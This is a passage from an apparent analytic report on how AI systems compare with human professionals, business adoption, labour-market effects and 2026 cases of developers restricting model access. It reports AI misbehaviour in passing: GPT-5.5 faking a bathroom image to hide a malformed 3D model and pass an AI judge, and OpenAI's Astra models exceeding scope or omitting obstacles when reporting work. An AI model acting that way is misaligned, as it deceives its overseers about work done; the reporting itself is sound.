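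Unreleased models matter because developers can use them for their own research or offer them to a few chosen customers. If a developer uses each new model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model four months behind the released version is seven months behind the one the developer's staff are using.

Holding models back for longer would make the public figures more misleading. If a leading developer began waiting nine months to release its models, its public models would stop improving for a while and open models would catch up with them. The measured lag would shrink, even if open models were as far behind the developer's unreleased models as before, or further. A narrowing gap on public tests is therefore good evidence that more people have access to strong models, but weak evidence that the leading developers have lost their advantage.

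## Controlled tests: where AI systems outperform people

Rankings such as Epoch AI's compare models with one another. To test whether a system outperforms people, researchers must give both the same work and judge the results by the same standard. Several groups have done this since 2025, with widely different results. Graders on one test of professional work judged the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at least as good as a person's 85% of the time, but on another test it was at least as good only 6% of the time.

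### Office work with full instructions

The 85% comes from *GDPval*, a test that OpenAI designed (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations in which people work mostly on computers and together earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into tasks. Each task includes a request, usually some files, and the finished product, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design drawing. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

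Other professionals from the same occupation then ranked the results without being told which came from a model. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which they rated its work as good as or better than the professional's. On the 220 tasks used for grading in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

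Counting ties as wins raises the model's score a little. Two equally good professionals would each score 55% if graders called a tie a tenth of the time. But a score of 84.9% still means the professional's product won only about 15% of the time. The grading was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. This may not have helped the models, since a grader who recognised AI work might have marked it down.

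The bigger limitation is that every task comes with complete instructions and involves no clarifying questions. Office workers often spend much of their time finding out what a client or manager wants. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context, and their test excluded work that involves talking to other people or using proprietary software.

Newer models don't always do better, either. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on its own version of GDPval. The ratings are Elo scores, which are calculated from wins and losses, and a 45-point gap means the higher-rated model should win about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have scored lower because it did less work on each task.

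### Complete freelance projects

GPT-5.5's 6% comes from the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built from work that freelancers had already completed. Its 240 projects include architectural plans, animations, product designs and data analysis (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The average project took a freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

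An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the whole project. Three human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent passes if a majority think that its work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. In 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports pass rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Scale Labs' public ranking, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, also puts Fable 5 first.

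An earlier figure for Fable 5 was slightly higher, at 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had tested the model on only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to it. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%.

Better models explain only part of the improvement since 2025, and some of it came from spending more. The first agents could spend at most $30 on a project, but the new limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The newer agents also had better software and a second AI that criticised their work until it passed review. The progress is still real, because a paying client would benefit from all these changes.

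At a 15.8% success rate, freelancers can still be cheaper than the AI. A client who spent the full $150 on every project would pay about $950 for each acceptable result, which is more than the freelancers' average price. Real costs would be lower, since most runs should end before reaching the limit. A client who knew in advance which projects suited the AI could save far more.

Checking the results takes skill too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to agree with human evaluators on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. For one of these projects, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was malformed. A judge has to inspect the 3D file to catch this.

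The type of work is a more likely explanation than project length for why GPT-5.5 does so much worse here than on GDPval. The average project takes about four times as long as a GDPval task, but AI agents were no less successful on the projects that took freelancers longest. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as testing tasks common to many professions, such as writing and searching the web. Their own projects involve more design, video and 3D work, which a system has to inspect visually and often fix in specialised software. In 2025, agents did best at jobs such as editing audio, making logos and writing reports. The projects that year's best agent passed were also cheap, together worth only 1.2% of the total value.

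### Longer tasks and unfamiliar games

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's January 2026 results, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about three and a half hours. By May, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. But METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

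To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. Suppose only five tasks in a test take longer than 16 hours, and a model completes three of them. One more failure would cut its success rate on these tasks from 60% to 40%, enough to move the estimated horizon from above that range to below it. A few tasks can now change the estimate this much for the strongest models. METR would need many more long tasks to measure these models properly, and each takes a skilled person days to complete.

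Time horizons use human completion times only to show how hard tasks are, not to compare a model's performance with people's. A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length. The measure is also based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety says this holds in some areas, such as coding, but did not find this pattern in its freelance projects.

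Another series of tests measures how well a system learns something new. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the first version, from 2019, in which the test taker sees a few examples of a grid changing and has to work out the rule and apply it. People need about 30 seconds for each of these puzzles and about five minutes for each one in the second version. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with interactive environments that resemble small video games, and the player has to discover the rules by acting.

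People can solve all of these environments, but the best AI model scored only about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, gives the higher score.

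The 62.7% figure is better for comparing Astra with other developers' models because all the models use the same harness. But customers buy a model together with the software around it, so the 99.9% figure may be a better measure of whether the product outperforms people. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says in the same OpenAI announcement that Astra beat the test's human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels. That is strong evidence that Astra can learn small games at least as efficiently as people, but much weaker evidence about learning an occupation, where people may wait months to find out whether a decision was right.

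### Persuading people

The most demanding comparison with human specialists is a set of persuasion experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Online participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it by text, usually for about 14 minutes. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The researchers measured how far each persuader moved opinions compared with a chat on a non-political topic.

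| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Their coaching involved practising against the AI and reviewing what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. After allowing for chance, the researchers found no evidence that any of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments was better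 than the AI.

The AI's advantage came mainly from writing more. It answered almost instantly, with about 294 words per message, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

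Human debaters might therefore do better aloud. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute would say about 240 words in those 95 seconds. But political campaigns already send billions of text messages, and no campaign has a reason to slow its AI down to give a human opponent a fair chance.

In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after exchanging messages with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £820,000 for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence. The amounts are tiny, and canvassers normally talk to donors instead of typing. Still, the experiment shows that AI can persuade people to act as well as to change their survey answers.

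Among participants who took a follow-up survey, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation long before an election would probably change few votes. Regular conversations with the same assistant might do more, but these experiments didn't test that.

The results make the earlier worry about AI advisers more concrete. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a political argument had equally good AI, developers could influence the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The human persuaders in the study were strangers to the people they talked to, so it doesn't show that an AI can out-argue someone's doctor or best friend.

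### Research and laboratory work

AI systems did much worse on open research questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested AI agents on the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents were given six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the papers' original authors rejected both results.

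Two papers are a small sample. Authors who have worked on a problem for months may undervalue a different approach, but they understand the problem far better than most reviewers. The result is consistent with Anthropic's finding that Claude "leads" about a quarter of its research and development tasks, since many of those tasks may be engineering. If AI speeds up engineering but still can't make progress on open questions, the pace of human research will continue to limit how quickly AI can improve itself.

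*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether AI can help beginners do what specialists do by comparing beginners who had AI help with beginners who did not. Both groups had very little laboratory experience, averaging less than 5 on a 30-point scale. AI help produced no statistically significant gain on the trial's main measure.

The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't show what current ones would do. A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't rule out a real effect. Suppose each group has 75 people, and 10 succeed without AI and 15 with it. That would be 50% more successes, but chance alone could easily produce such a difference.

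Beginners gained much more from AI on biology problems they could solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI help raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, and on many of the tests they scored close to or above human experts. The exception was a set of long virology questions, on which beginners did about as well without AI as with it. A written problem gives the AI nearly all the information it needs, whereas a beginner in a laboratory may not notice the mistake that is ruining the experiment and so can't ask about it.

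### What a winning score leaves out

A system that beats the average person may still lose to a specialist. In the persuasion experiments, the AI's advantage over random online workers was nearly twice its advantage over elite debaters. If the debaters had been five points more persuasive, they would have beaten the AI, even though it beat the online workers. This matters for livelihoods because clients compare AI with the professional they would otherwise hire. A system that drafts contracts better than most adults is no threat to lawyers if nearly all lawyers draft better ones.

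A system that outperforms people at separate tasks may still be unable to do a whole job reliably. If a job has ten independent steps that must all go right, a system that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the job only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 93% per step, it would complete about half the jobs, and at 99% about 90%. A system can therefore seem useless for whole jobs for years, then quickly become useful after fairly small gains in reliability.

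The steps in a real job aren't fully independent. A system that misunderstands the brief may fail at all of them, while one that notices an early mistake can correct it. If a human supervisor catches and fixes half the failures in the ten-step example, success per step rises from 80% to 90%, and the whole job succeeds about 35% of the time instead of 11%. Supervisors can therefore remain valuable even when the AI is better than they are at every step.

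Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI could automate whole digital professions. Both tests use well-defined tasks that need little outside information. A freelance illustrator also has to find clients, agree on a price and work out what a client means by "something warmer". An illustrator who loses the drawing work to AI may keep these other tasks, but they may not pay enough to live on.

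Most of these tests compare AI with people who work without it, and people who use AI may perform differently. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that their human persuaders couldn't send AI-written messages. That was necessary for a fair comparison, but a real campaign could let its staff use AI. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that professionals could save time and money by asking a model for a draft, checking it, and doing the work themselves if the model kept failing.

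A specialist can lose work before AI can do the whole job, because a client might hire a cheaper beginner who uses AI, or another specialist whom AI has made twice as fast. Only records of hiring and pay can show how often this happens. Working with AI protects people only while they improve the result. If the AI does just as well alone, a client has little reason to pay for a person as well.

| AI compared with people | Task | People compared | Newest result |
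|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly ahead | Changing strangers' views on policy by text | Online workers, canvassers and elite debaters | AI shifts opinions by 4 to 8 points more |
| Clearly ahead | Raising small donations by text | Professional canvassers | AI adds 21 pence per £1, canvassers about 7 |
| Clearly ahead | Office tasks with full instructions | Experienced professionals | GPT-5.5 is as good or better in 84.9% of comparisons |
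| Mixed | Learning unfamiliar games | People, who can solve every environment | GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% with the standard harness, 99.9% with OpenAI's features |
| Mixed | Long technical tasks | Skilled people, whose times set the scale | Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of at least 16 hours, the limit of METR's test |
| Mixed | Helping beginners in biology | Beginners without AI | Large gains at a computer, no significant gain in the laboratory with mid-2025 models |
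| Behind | Complete freelance projects | The freelancers who did the original work | Claude Fable 5 matches or beats them on 15.8% |
| Behind | Open-ended AI research | Authors of two unpublished papers | The authors rejected both of the agents' results |

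## Records of use: consumer demand, adoption and jobs

ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026, roughly one person in seven worldwide. Growth has slowed since the start of 2026, when the number reached 900 million after more than doubling in a year, according to The Decoder's *New Top 100 AI list shows a maturing market* (2026). Over the next eight months it grew by a third. The latest figure, relayed in Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), comes from OpenAI, and Epoch AI warns that companies sometimes make false claims despite legal incentives not to. Anyone who opens ChatGPT at least once in a week counts as a weekly user, so the figure doesn't distinguish a person who asks for one recipe from a programmer who uses it all day.

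### How customers divide among providers

ChatGPT's estimated share of the chatbot market is below 50% by monthly users but above 81% by sessions. The first estimate is from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reported in Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground* (2026). The second is from EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026), which covers the websites and apps of six chatbots. The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping* (2026) gives Similarweb's figures for website visits.

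| What the share counts | Date | ChatGPT | Google's Gemini | Anthropic's Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Website visits | February 2026 | 61.7% | 24.4% | 3.3% |
| Website and app sessions | September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% |

Much of the difference comes from how often people return. Dividing Graphite's 61 billion ChatGPT sessions by Sensor Tower's 1.11 billion users gives about 55 sessions per user per month. The same calculation for the five rivals gives about 13. The ratio is rough because the two estimates cover different months and markets, but it suggests that many people have tried a rival and ChatGPT is still the one they open every day.

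The market is highly concentrated by either count. American competition agencies apply that label to markets that score above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Sensor Tower's shares give a score of about 3,060, and Graphite's give at least 6,560. Sensor Tower's figures also show concentration falling, from a score of at least 4,590 in December 2024, when ChatGPT had 65.3% of users.

Anthropic leads among businesses. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to more than 70,000 American organisations, tracks which AI companies its customers pay. In October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). A year earlier, OpenAI's share was the same and Anthropic's was 16.6%. SpaceXAI reached 6.3%, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Ramp's figures probably understate Google's share, because many firms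 get Gemini with an office subscription and never pay for it separately.

Ramp found that 1% of businesses account for 80% of what its customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, the top 1% spent a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm spent $16.32. The heaviest spenders are mostly technology, finance and technical-services companies backed by venture capital, so a downturn in start-up funding could reduce both developers' revenue at once. Because spending is so concentrated, a few hundred customers have far more influence over the developers than hundreds of millions of people who use a free chatbot.

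### Paying for the newest model

Business customers have been selective about buying the strongest model, although in theory a slightly better model could win most of the market. Ramp judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to be the strongest model on sale in July 2026. It cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reports that after a month Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. Sol made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, concluded that Fable 5 had shown the upper limit of what businesses would pay. After only a month, however, some firms may not have had time to test the model.

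Firms still pay extra for strong models. In September, the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 67.7% of spending but supplied only about 45% of tokens, so their tokens cost roughly two and a half times as much as those from cheaper models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through the model marketplace OpenRouter, also found that many users paid more for quality or reliability, while hobbyists were very sensitive to cost. Spending on OpenRouter has also become more concentrated. When *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) weighted usage by dollars, concentration among developers rose by 72%.

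Companies get no benefit from some of this premium. Fortune's *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (2026) describes many tasks as "intelligence-saturated", meaning that an older model already does them as well as the newest one. Tomás Hernando Kofman, whose company Not Diamond helps businesses choose between models, told Fortune that most companies use the most powerful model for everything. He has an interest in saying so, but Ramp's customers also seem to be concluding that they don't need the most powerful model for every task. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that some have made cheaper models the default for all staff, and that the average price they pay per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September.

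Lower prices could increase total spending if customers bought enough extra tokens. Customers did so through July, but token spending then grew by only 1.5% across August and September.

### How easily customers switch

At least half of the Ramp customers that pay for AI pay both leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for AI, and the shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI added up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% must have paid both. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) adds that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier. Long contracts don't seem to keep firms from switching. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Kharazian wrote that businesses describe their deals with the developers as fairly unrestrictive, based on what some of them told him.

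Some firms use platforms that offer open-weight models, often from China, alongside closed ones. Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that 96.4% of these firms still paid OpenAI or Anthropic. So far, firms have mostly used cheap models in addition to the leaders' products rather than as replacements.

The software that firms build is less flexible than the firms are. On OpenRouter, where changing models is unusually easy, only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in the latest month studied. A firm might still switch a single-model application to another model, but that can take a lot of work. Nagle, a researcher interviewed by MIT's Sloan business school, said that companies build "a whole ecosystem" around a closed model, which makes moving to an open one costly at first.

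Consumers can change chatbots by opening another website, and some do. About 20% of ChatGPT's weekly web users also use Gemini in the same week. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found that 82.4% of respondents had used at least two assistants in the past six months, but they were recruited mainly through Reddit groups and professional networks, and only 170 people answered that question fully. The sample also showed signs of habit, since people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had come to it from a competitor.

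### Could personal agents lock people in?

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argued in November 2026 that this freedom may not last. By then, all the major developers had begun selling personal agents that shop, book travel and deal with public services for their users. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) sets out the institute's argument that companies such as Google can spread their agents through products people already own and feed them data that rivals can't get. It lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products that they can tie to their assistants.

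Colville argues that if users became locked in, the agent's owner could charge merchants high commissions, steer purchases towards its partners, and use personal data to charge each customer as much as possible. The owner would also influence which news people see. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) had already warned that agents run by the dominant platforms would increase lock-in and surveillance, and proposed agents controlled by users instead.

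An agent could be much harder to leave than a chatbot because it may hold years of a user's preferences and permission to use dozens of accounts. If a rival's agent is worth $5 a month more to someone, but switching takes ten hours that they value at $20 each, they need 40 months to recover the $200. If they could transfer their data and permissions in an hour, they would need only four months. A firm could therefore keep most of its customers despite having a worse product if switching takes long enough.

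The evidence on switching can't refute this argument, because most of it concerns chatbots and coding tools, and mass-market personal agents appeared only in mid-2026. The first signs about agents are mixed. Ramp attributes part of SpaceXAI's rapid growth to its popular agent, Grok Bot, which suggests that a challenger can still win customers quickly. Google seems to lag in agents for business, despite having one of the largest collections of products to build on. Ramp (2026) found that the share of token usage made up of cached tokens, a rough indicator of agent use, was less than half as high for Google as for its peers. But Gemini's share of consumers has risen by half since December 2024, and Ramp says that Google and Microsoft have indirect lock-in through their office software.

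FitzGerald, in *OpenClaw shows AI agents don't need to be vertically integrated*, thinks the market has yet to settle. He cites OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run themselves, as evidence that users need not depend on a single company. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also expects users to keep some choice, and compares the contest to that between smartphone platforms, where two systems survived. That is fairly modest reassurance about concentration, since both smartphone companies charge app developers commissions much like those Colville fears.

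### Does adoption change how firms work?

According to the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. Ramp's figure is more than twice as high. Inc. Russia (2026) explains that many of Ramp's customers are technology companies, and that Ramp records payments while the Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI. The Census figure is the better guide to the whole economy, though Ramp's is more useful for following early adopters.

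Most companies don't report that AI has affected their profits. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. McKinsey relies on managers' estimates, which can't separate the effect of AI from other changes that year. The effect could also have grown at the same firms without changing the 37%, because a firm counts once whether it gained 1% or 20%.

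People still seem to start and supervise most of this work. Ramp reasoned that agents working by themselves would keep going while the office was closed. But Sunday's share of business token usage fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card transactions (6.5%). If usage were spread evenly over the week, Sunday's share would be 14.3%. These figures don't measure how many people agents replace. One employee who supervises ten agents from Monday to Friday could do the work of several former colleagues without adding to Sunday's usage.

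Software development is where AI should have the clearest effects, since engineering teams account for 72% of the business spending that Ramp can assign to a department. A study of 802 developers found that AI use was associated with about twice as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. If developers choose when to start using a tool, however, they may start just as a busy project begins, and a simple before-and-after comparison would then count the extra work as an effect of the tool. Pull requests also vary greatly in size and usefulness.

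Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. Releases would be expected to grow less than coding activity if writing code is only part of the job. For example, a release might need 100 hours of work, 36 of them spent writing code. A tool that makes coding 2.8 times as fast cuts those 36 hours to 13 and the total to 77, so the team can make 30% more releases in the same time. The other 64 hours are spent deciding what to build, reviewing changes and fixing what breaks. Downloads also depend on whether people want more software.

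### Young workers and the jobs AI can do

Firms that spend heavily on AI have been hiring. Ramp (2026) and the workforce-data company Revelio Labs studied 21,599 American firms and found that headcount grew 10.2% in the two years after a firm adopted AI. Entry-level headcount grew 12% at the firms that invested most. Light users saw no statistically significant change.

The study gives much weaker evidence that AI caused the hiring. The adopters were already larger and growing faster than other firms, and more of them had venture capital. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI and hire staff in the same month without either causing the other. Records of one firm's staff also can't show jobs lost at a competitor it has overtaken. But these results would be hard to explain if heavy AI use usually led firms to cut staff within two years.

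The best evidence of harm concerns people starting their careers. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated their "Canaries" study at Stanford. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The study uses records from ADP, a large payroll company, so it measures employment directly instead of relying on managers' accounts.

A 19% gap does not mean that a fifth of these young workers lost their jobs. The gap would also be 19% if employment in less exposed jobs had grown by 23% while employment in exposed jobs stayed the same. Most of the adjustment could come from firms that stopped hiring beginners but kept their existing staff. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

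Comparing jobs that are more and less exposed to AI removes anything that affects both equally, such as a general recession, but not a shock that hits mainly the exposed jobs. Programming is among the most exposed, and technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and then cut back when interest rates rose. That cutback could look like an effect of AI, especially since ChatGPT appeared at about the same time.

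Remote work is another possible cause. Beginners learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a company whose staff work from home may prefer people who need less training. The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate because the jobs people can do from home are largely the computer-based jobs that AI can help with. In the 2025 version of their study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen excluded occupations suited to remote work and still found a gap. Remote work could therefore explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

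Wu found no spike in unemployment among graduates. This is compatible with the Stanford result, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in sales or go back to university, and wouldn't count as unemployed in either case. If a tenth of graduates would normally enter highly exposed jobs and 19% of those jobs disappeared, about 1.9% of graduates would have to do something else. If three-quarters of them found other work, graduate unemployment would rise by less than half a percentage point. The unemployment rate is therefore a poor measure of this kind of harm, but Wu's finding does rule out the claim that AI has already put large numbers of graduates out of work.

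### Why strong test results and small economic effects can both be true

A system can match an experienced professional on a well-described office task and still have little effect on the economy, because most firms barely use it. Suppose the 22% of firms that use AI apply it to a tenth of their work, and it halves the time that work takes. Those firms save 5% of their labour. If they are of average size, the whole economy saves 1.1% of its labour, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in output.

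Profits are an even less sensitive measure. If every translation agency can produce drafts at half the cost, competition forces them all to lower their prices, and customers get most of the benefit. Managers could then truthfully report that AI had not raised profits, even as translators' income fell.

The slowest part of a job also limits what AI can add. In the software example, even a tool that wrote code instantly would cut the 100 hours only to 64 and raise releases by 56%. Larger gains would need AI that could also do the reviewing and decide what to build. Improvements in those areas might have a much greater effect than earlier ones that raised test scores just as much, because they would remove the delay holding up the rest of the work.

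Economy-wide averages can hide rapid change in one kind of work. Customer-support teams' share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October. Payroll records may take a year or more to show whether the firms spending this money then hired fewer support staff.

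## Case reports: what firms have done with capabilities others lack

Most records of use describe models that anyone could buy. Several times in 2026, however, OpenAI or Anthropic let some people have a capability and withheld it from others. These cases prove that private firms can choose who gets a capability, and they show how the firms chose on those occasions. They can't show how often firms do this, because outsiders usually hear of a restriction only when a firm announces it or a customer complains. They are also weak evidence of motive, because a firm could issue the same press release whether it held back a model for safety or to favour its best customers.

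### Anthropic and Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model yet, but did not offer it to the public. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the company said AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Both attackers and defenders can use such a tool, so Anthropic proposed giving defenders a head start.

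Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 partners that received access at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more. The company promised up to $100 million in free use. Shared equally among 200 organisations, that would be $500,000 each, which would matter far more to a volunteer software project than to Apple.

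Everyone else had to wait for access, and the announcement mentions no appeal for organisations Anthropic didn't choose, though it describes the kind it wanted. All 11 launch partners have their headquarters in the United States, so a hospital or bank elsewhere depended on American companies to find and fix flaws in its software. Two of the partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and their excluded competitors had to do without the model. In *The “Safety” Cartel*, aicentral relays an argument that the arrangement could break antitrust law.

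Observers disagreed about whether the restriction was justified. Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's reasoning in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* and expected similar abilities to spread before long. InfoQ (2026) described a Reddit discussion about whether the excitement was hype or marketing, in which people recalled that OpenAI had announced GPT-2 but withheld it over safety concerns. AISI's test results for Mythos Preview support Anthropic's claim about the danger but don't settle its motive, since withholding a model also attracts attention, and a company short of chips may not have been able to serve an expensive model to everyone.

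If AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cyber security applied to Mythos Preview, defenders had roughly half a year before anyone could download a comparable tool.

Anthropic had narrowed the restriction by September. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a page on a personal website, the company has since September 1 offered what it describes as one model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, which declines high-risk cyber and life-science requests or passes them to another model. Only vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser limits. A translation agency that Anthropic hadn't chosen, and that had no interest in hacking, couldn't use the model at all in April, but by September it lacked only abilities it didn't need.

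### OpenAI and the Astra models

OpenAI restricted its next model, Astra, by type of request from the beginning. In August 2026, it delayed the model after tests suggested that Astra had dangerous hacking abilities. Meanwhile, it gave vetted defenders a version of an older model that refused fewer of their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the public would get the model soon, but only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features.

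The testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to name the organisations and that it regards cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. The secrecy may be justified, since attackers could use a public list to choose targets. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether OpenAI chose the organisations that most needed protection or the ones most likely to become large customers. OpenAI has separately committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to its cyber programme. Local governments, community banks and non-profit organisations can register their interest, but OpenAI still decides who gets the help.

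Later in September, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Shelving the model cost OpenAI sales, so it is better evidence of restraint than a restriction that doesn't affect the largest customers. The loss was limited, however, because GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17. By then OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was two days from its stock market debut.

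According to OpenAI's safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than the original GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be better than GPT-6.1, but outsiders can't tell without the same test results for GPT-6.1.

The new model was also much better at hacking. In an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, it succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In a separate evaluation, it failed all 15 of the hardest challenges. OpenAI tightened the default limits and acknowledged that they would obstruct some legitimate research. As a result, independent researchers outside the vetted group get less help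 from the new model than from its predecessor, even with security work that OpenAI permits.

### OpenAI and Cursor

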